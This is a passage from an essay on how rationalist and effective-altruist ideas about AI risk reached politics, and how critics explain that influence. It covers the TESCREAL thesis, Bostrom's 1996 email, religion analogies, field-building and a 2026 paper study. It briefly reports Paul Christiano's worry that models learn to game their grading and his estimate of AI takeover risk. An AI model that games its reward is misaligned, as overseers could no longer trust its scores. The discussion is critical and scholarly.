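Trump called the proposed slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Others attacked the old communities by name. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) used "effective altruist" as an insult for Amodei. In February, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Mathur reports that on 16 September an account linked to Hegseth's department posted a picture of Trump with the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

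Officials' denunciations of effective altruism are a sign of some influence, since officials rarely denounce obscure movements. They do not show that effective altruists were directing the companies or politicians who wanted limits. The label helped opponents because it made a widespread worry sound like a sect's belief.

The people warning about AI had become much more varied. In 2000 the warning that superintelligence might kill everyone came from Yudkowsky and a few others on a mailing list. In November 2026 Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano told the same audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *Forbes Australia*. He worried that training rewards models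 for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano helped to invent that kind of training, and for years he had been the best-known advocate of a more hopeful view than Yudkowsky's, in which AI would develop more gradually.

Unlike Christiano, who had attended MIRI's workshops, Hinton did not come from these communities. He left Google in 2023, saying that recent progress in language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might overtake people. MIRI's own account of that year gives much of the credit for the change in public opinion to ChatGPT, and to Hinton and Bengio for speaking out. ChatGPT seems to have changed more minds in a few months than MIRI had in two decades of argument.

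The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's change of forecast helps separate the effect of events from that of arguments, because he had known the arguments for years. He interviewed Yudkowsky at length in 2023, and earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. On 13 November he announced that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Yudkowsky's case had not become more persuasive in the meantime, but AI had advanced quickly in mathematics, which was a major reason for the change.

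Many other people worry about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with Yudkowsky or mathematics. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Regulators have reacted to particular incidents. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents under its ordinary consumer-protection powers.

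The communities' influence is easiest to trace in the language and questions that newcomers adopted after events alarmed them. When Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI in 2023, he asked each guest for a "p(doom)", rationalist slang for the probability of catastrophe, while other senators took notes. Trump has also adopted the word "superintelligence", but mainly because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

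## How critics and historians explain the influence of these communities

Critics and historians explain in four main ways how ideas from a few mailing lists reached company heads and senators. Some trace the ideas to eugenics, and some treat them as a religion. Others describe how donors and activists built a research field, and still others place the ideas in the history of liberal thought.

People on all sides tend to merge three questions: where an idea came from, who gains from it, and whether it is true. For example, the claim that a superintelligence might kill everyone spread partly through a mailing list whose members hoped to live forever, and it may help AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Neither fact shows whether the claim is true. Where a claim came from and who gains from it matter more when the public has to take somebody's word for it, as when a company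 redacts the evidence.

### Descent from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, developed the TESCREAL argument with the philosopher Émile Torres. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists look forward to minds spreading through the universe, and longtermists think the welfare of future generations should be a leading moral priority. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper that Gebru and Torres published in 2024. They used the movements' own writings, press investigations of their finances, and histories of eugenics. Their argument has roughly four steps:

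1. The same people founded, led or joined several of the seven movements, which therefore form one overlapping community.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and their preoccupation with intelligence survives in the later movements. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics, which relies on new technology where the first tried to control who had children.
3. Sympathetic billionaires put tens of billions of dollars behind the shared vision, which helped to make AGI the goal of an industry.
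4. The race for AGI harms people now. It produces systems with no defined purpose, uses enormous resources, and lets companies pose as guardians of humanity while they avoid answering for the damage.

The first step holds up best. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Goertzel all came through the Extropians' circle, and each helped shape what came later. But in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements a "TESCREAList". That test is loose enough to include both Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop, and Marc Andreessen, who regards such caution as a kind of murder. Andreessen used the label in his Twitter profile for a while.

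The connection with eugenics is real but too loose to support the argument. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, but the Extropians took their programme mainly from cryonics, free-market economics and science fiction. The strength of the connection also depends on what "eugenics" means. American eugenics programmes sterilised about 60,000 people, whereas philosophers use "liberal eugenics" for choices made by parents rather than the state, which include screening embryos during fertility treatment. Torres replies that contempt for supposedly less intelligent people has survived the change of method.

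The recorded gifts to these organisations come to far less than tens of billions, so a figure that large would have to include pledges or investments as well. But people can invest in AI companies for profit without holding any theory about posthumans.

Gebru and Torres's argument about harm doesn't depend on eugenics. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry. Nobody can list everything a system meant for any task will have to do, so they argue that such systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", in the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Developers can still test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but good results on those tests are weak evidence about unknown dangers. Yudkowsky would agree with much of this, even though Torres treats him as a leading member of the TESCREAL bundle.

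Gebru and Torres's claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI is the hardest part of their explanation to test. Both accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, and Torres accepts that Google and Microsoft want profits. Their explanation fits the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI much better than it fits the neural-network research that both companies depended on.

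### The messages about race

In 2022 Torres came across an email that Nick Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student in London. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* reproduces part of it. Bostrom wrote that Black people "are more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant average IQ, but that most people would hear hatred, which he illustrated with a racial slur. He was arguing that people outside the list would react badly to the bluntness he and others on it enjoyed.

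Torres asked others in the discussion whether the email was genuine, and one confirmed it. Torres also wrote to Anders Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom. In *Apology for an Old Email*, published on 9 January 2023, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He said he had apologised within 24 hours in 1996. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in ability, and left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He rejected eugenics as most people understand the word, but favoured letting parents make wide use of genetic screening.

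Many readers thought Bostrom had apologised for the slur but not retracted the claim. The word "then" is also hard to reconcile with the email, in which he said he believed the sentence. Oxford University condemned the email and investigated. That August, Bostrom added extracts from its findings to his apology. In them, the investigators said they did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

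Other messages were at least as bad. Den Otter, who had argued with Yudkowsky about becoming a superintelligence, wrote that he would most desire the separation of the white and black races. In 1997 a group of Extropians at MIT told new students that women and minority students there were on average less intelligent than the rest. Some list members objected to den Otter's and Bostrom's messages. These examples show that people could say such things on the list and remain members, but a handful chosen from such a busy list cannot show how common such messages were, and nobody seems to have counted them.

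The scandal also split effective altruists. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as reprehensible (Hashim, 2023, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*). The next day a member named Habryka complained that the Centre was pretending to speak for a community it did not accurately represent. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, Habiba Banu, a member of the movement, called the email harmful and wrong and the apology cowardly. A Nigerian reader living in Britain replied that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, because he had not pretended to hold more acceptable views.

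The quarrel shows that the movement had no settled doctrine on race. But it also gives Torres some support, because several members treated frankness about one's beliefs as the main issue and the harm to Black people as secondary.

According to Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres began as a critic of transhumanism in the mid-2000s, then took part in the movement for about a decade and identified as a longtermist until around 2019. This experience was useful because Torres had met Sandberg at conferences and knew which old documents mattered. But people who deeply regret a former belief may also look for the worst in it.

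Torres's use of a 2002 paper by Bostrom shows why readers should check quotations against their sources. Torres quotes Bostrom on the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, to the detriment of civilisation. Torres does not mention that Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising, and that human evolution was probably too slow for the problem to matter before technology made it irrelevant. In full, the passage is still uncomfortable to read, but much less of a warning than the excerpt suggests.

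### Guilt by association

In their reply to Gebru and Torres, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, argue that the TESCREAL thesis relies on guilt by association. Hughes is an awkward case for Gebru and Torres because he is both a leading transhumanist and a socialist. He and Sennesh discussed what a futurism of the left might look like on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

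*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, objects that anyone can group an opponent's view with several bad ones and then blame the opponent for the whole group, much as a preacher might hold atheists responsible for the crimes of godless regimes. That is a good reason not to judge longtermism by den Otter's emails. But many members of the TESCREAL set did share mailing lists, conferences and donors, so the grouping isn't arbitrary. A historian can use it to trace people and money without using it to decide who was right.

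Ozy Brennan, a writer who knows these communities well, concedes more to Torres. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely decide how it goes. The acronym helps outsiders see these assumptions, but Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a debate as the creed of everyone in it, when an effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

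They also disagree about what longtermism leads to. Torres quotes a calculation by Bostrom. If there is a 1% chance that the future will hold 10⁵² lives, the expected number is 10⁵⁰. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, then saves an expected 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's own figure was smaller but still vastly larger than the present population. Torres fears that anyone who accepts such calculations could justify almost any sacrifice of living people.

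Brennan answers that philosophers in these movements usually treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. People who devote their careers to AI risk mostly think the danger is large and close, and the big funders divide their money between present and future people. The record mostly supports Brennan, since Karnofsky and leading figures at the Singularity Institute had both rejected tiny probabilities as a reason to donate. But Brennan also gives Torres's side some support by saying that the danger lies in people acting on philosophical conclusions outside the classroom.

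Brennan then attacks Torres's politics, including calls to slow or halt technological innovation and to end economic growth, and asks what would happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. The question is reasonable, but its answer is irrelevant to where transhumanism came from. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology* goes further and traces the critics' own language to twentieth-century Christian disputes about the millennium, so if an embarrassing ancestry could refute a view, it would refute the critics' view too.

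### Religion without a god

Torres calls the TESCREAL bundle a religion for atheists, in which AGI is the god and cryonics offers resurrection. John Horgan made a similar charge against Kurzweil in 2008. Scholars of religion have developed the comparison more carefully.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci found that Moravec and Kurzweil told a story with the same structure as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In this story, the present world is painfully limited, a perfect one will soon replace it, and people will enter the new world in purified bodies or as software with no bodies. Geraci also thought the story had practical uses, because its promise of salvation attracts readers, prestige and research money.

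The anthropologist Beth Singler studies how people talk about AI, often online. For one study she collected tweets whose writers felt "blessed by the algorithm", usually because a website had shown their work to more people. Many were joking, but they still chose religious words for a system that affected their lives in ways they could not see. She has also written about Roko's basilisk as implicit religion, meaning commitments that work like religious ones among people who would not call themselves religious. Unlike a list of doctrines, her approach helps explain how readers who did not believe in God could lie awake over a future machine's judgement.

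The comparison with religion helps explain why the Singularity appealed so strongly to some people and why they found it hard to discuss calmly. It explains their forecasts less well. Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence that people chose dates so that AI would arrive in time to save them. Believers in the Singularity have also moved their dates both earlier and later as evidence came in. Religious groups revise failed prophecies too, but they rarely publish figures, such as a doubling time, that outsiders can check.

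The comparison also cannot show that a forecast is false. During the Cold War, people who warned of nuclear war, some of them preachers, also described a sudden end of the world brought on by human pride, but the missiles were real. Brennan adds that atheists have sought meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it.

### Building a field

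Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues attribute the communities' influence to the way they are organised. In a study that first appeared in 2023, they described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share moral commitments, methods and standards of evidence. They examined four kinds of activity through which its members produce knowledge and recruit: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each activity supplies people and ideas to the others. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice on which job would help reduce it, win an essay prize and then join a laboratory or a government office.

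This explanation fits the evidence well. It accounts for how a few hundred people reached posts from which they could advise ministers, without assuming a secret plan. Because it comes from studying how the community works, it cannot measure how much would have happened anyway. Nor does it show whether the community is right. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas used the same term for experts who were right that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer and who helped to bring about a ban on them.

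Ahmed and colleagues worry that a community that funds, judges and rewards its own research may seldom hear from anyone who rejects its assumptions. The Singularity Institute was like this before Karnofsky criticized it, and its successors became much larger and richer but remained partly insular.

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, is much more critical of field-building. In *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), she calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists first presented their technologies as a way of saving lives. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that hardly any other small gift could do as much good, and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, said much the same about his own research. Later, she argues, transhumanists found that warnings of catastrophe worked better than promises.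 She cites Hughes's advice in 2002 that they would win more support if they stressed safety and fairness.

Gleiberman shows convincingly that much of the agenda stayed the same. Prediction markets, life extension and superintelligence appear both in Extropian writings and among the interests of later funders. Her evidence that the agenda was disguised is weaker. Hughes published his advice openly while arguing against the Extropians. GiveWell spent its early years recommending charities that fought malaria and other diseases of poverty, and its co-founder told donors in 2012 not to support the Singularity Institute. It is unlikely that GiveWell would have done this if it had been carrying out a plan to bring transhumanism into philanthropy covertly.

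Her theory is also difficult to test because it counts both enthusiasm for AI and fear of it as evidence of transhumanism. She explains the fear by borrowing the idea of "inoculation", in which people admit a project's dangers in advance to protect it from criticism. This explanation fits companies that warn about AI while building it, but it fits MIRI poorly because MIRI wants governments to stop the work, even if its leaders still hope for superintelligence one day.

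### Three liberal futures

In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier distinguishes three views of what transhumanists thought would bring the future about, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. The last column gives a case from the communities' history that fits each view.

| Future | What brings it about | A case that fits |
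|---|---|---|
| **Promethean** | Individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves | Max More's principle of self-transformation |
| **Spontaneous** | Markets, which put scattered knowledge to use | Hanson's proposal for betting on scientific questions |
| **Scalar** | Adding up everyone's interests rationally over the long term | Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" |

Taillandier treats all three as attempts to rethink liberalism after the Second World War. This reading explains some quarrels that are hard to see when the groups are lumped together as TESCREAL. People who trust markets to discover the best future have reason to resist any central authority, but those who add up the interests of trillions of future people may want one to prevent a fatal mistake. Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over a single project versus a whole economy looks partly like a disagreement between these two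 kinds of liberal.

Her other essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, labels the movement's changing political visions libertarian, liberal and conservative. "Conservative" fits because reducing existential risk means preserving intelligence and civilisation. Yudkowsky's career follows this course closely, from his rule of nonsuppression to his campaign for a worldwide ban.

The communities moved in different directions. Effective accelerationists revived the ideal of boundless expansion in 2022, as the argument about extinction was reaching governments. Intellectual history can explain how people shared a vocabulary but drew opposite conclusions from it. It explains less well why investors and officials started listening, which depended on money and working machines.

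### Who gains

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that visions of AGI, space colonies and endless life attract technology billionaires because they present every problem as one that technology can solve, justify unlimited growth for their companies, and promise escape from death. He also disputed the science. Mars, for example, would be a very poor refuge even after a disaster on Earth, because it has almost no breathable air and little protection from radiation.

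In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, Farrell (2025) compares the prophets of AGI to the alchemists whom the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II supported in the hope of finding the Philosopher's Stone. The hopes are strikingly similar, but Rudolf also employed Johannes Kepler, who during his service worked out how the planets move, so a patron's unrealistic hopes are a poor guide to which of his projects will succeed. AI companies already sell systems that do skilled work, while alchemists never made gold, so Becker's doubts about Mars seem stronger than his doubts about AI.

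*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how uncertainty about what AGI will do helps the companies developing it. They can present building it as a moral duty, either to prevent a catastrophe or to save lives that would be lost through delay. Either way, people are expected to accept sacrifices now for a future that nobody can check.

A speaker's interest in a claim weakens it as evidence to the extent that he would make the claim even if it were false. Suppose listeners think there is an even chance that AGI is near. If a chief executive would announce that it is near 90% of the time whether or not it is, the announcement should not change their minds. If he would announce it 90% of the time when it is near but 60% of the time when it isn't, their estimate should rise from 50% to 60%. A warning deserves more weight when an engineer gives up a large salary to issue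 it, although she may still be wrong.

Critics also have interests, since researchers who study discrimination and those who study catastrophe compete for grants, jobs and legislators' attention. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a common charge from the first group, that rich people worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI until everyone else has. This may well explain why some of them chose the subject, but it doesn't explain Hinton's change of mind and has no bearing on how large the risk is.

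### From history to policy

By 2026 critics were applying these arguments to research budgets and company rules. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) connect the TESCREAL thesis with the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. They expected safety researchers to ignore harm to Black people, and stated in advance which results would prove them wrong. They then used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025.

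Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to about 1,290 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers.

Some of this follows from how Silva and Oduro defined their classes. They put each paper into exactly one class, and defined ethics to include discrimination and safety to mean work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, so a paper mainly about racial harm would almost always count as ethics. Only 254 papers in the whole collection, less than 0.4%, focused on race, so the neglect extends far beyond safety research. More than half of the safety papers appeared in 2025, well after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that working products drew in more researchers than two decades of field-building had.

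Silva and Oduro's evidence about companies is harder to dismiss. The safety frameworks of leading developers set thresholds for help with weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, and companies must act when these are crossed. Most set no threshold for discrimination, no matter how many people a model might deny a job or a home. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and NVIDIA's requires an independent ethics committee to review large-scale unlawful discrimination. Other companies could adopt NVIDIA's rule without first settling whether superintelligence is near or who was first to worry about it.
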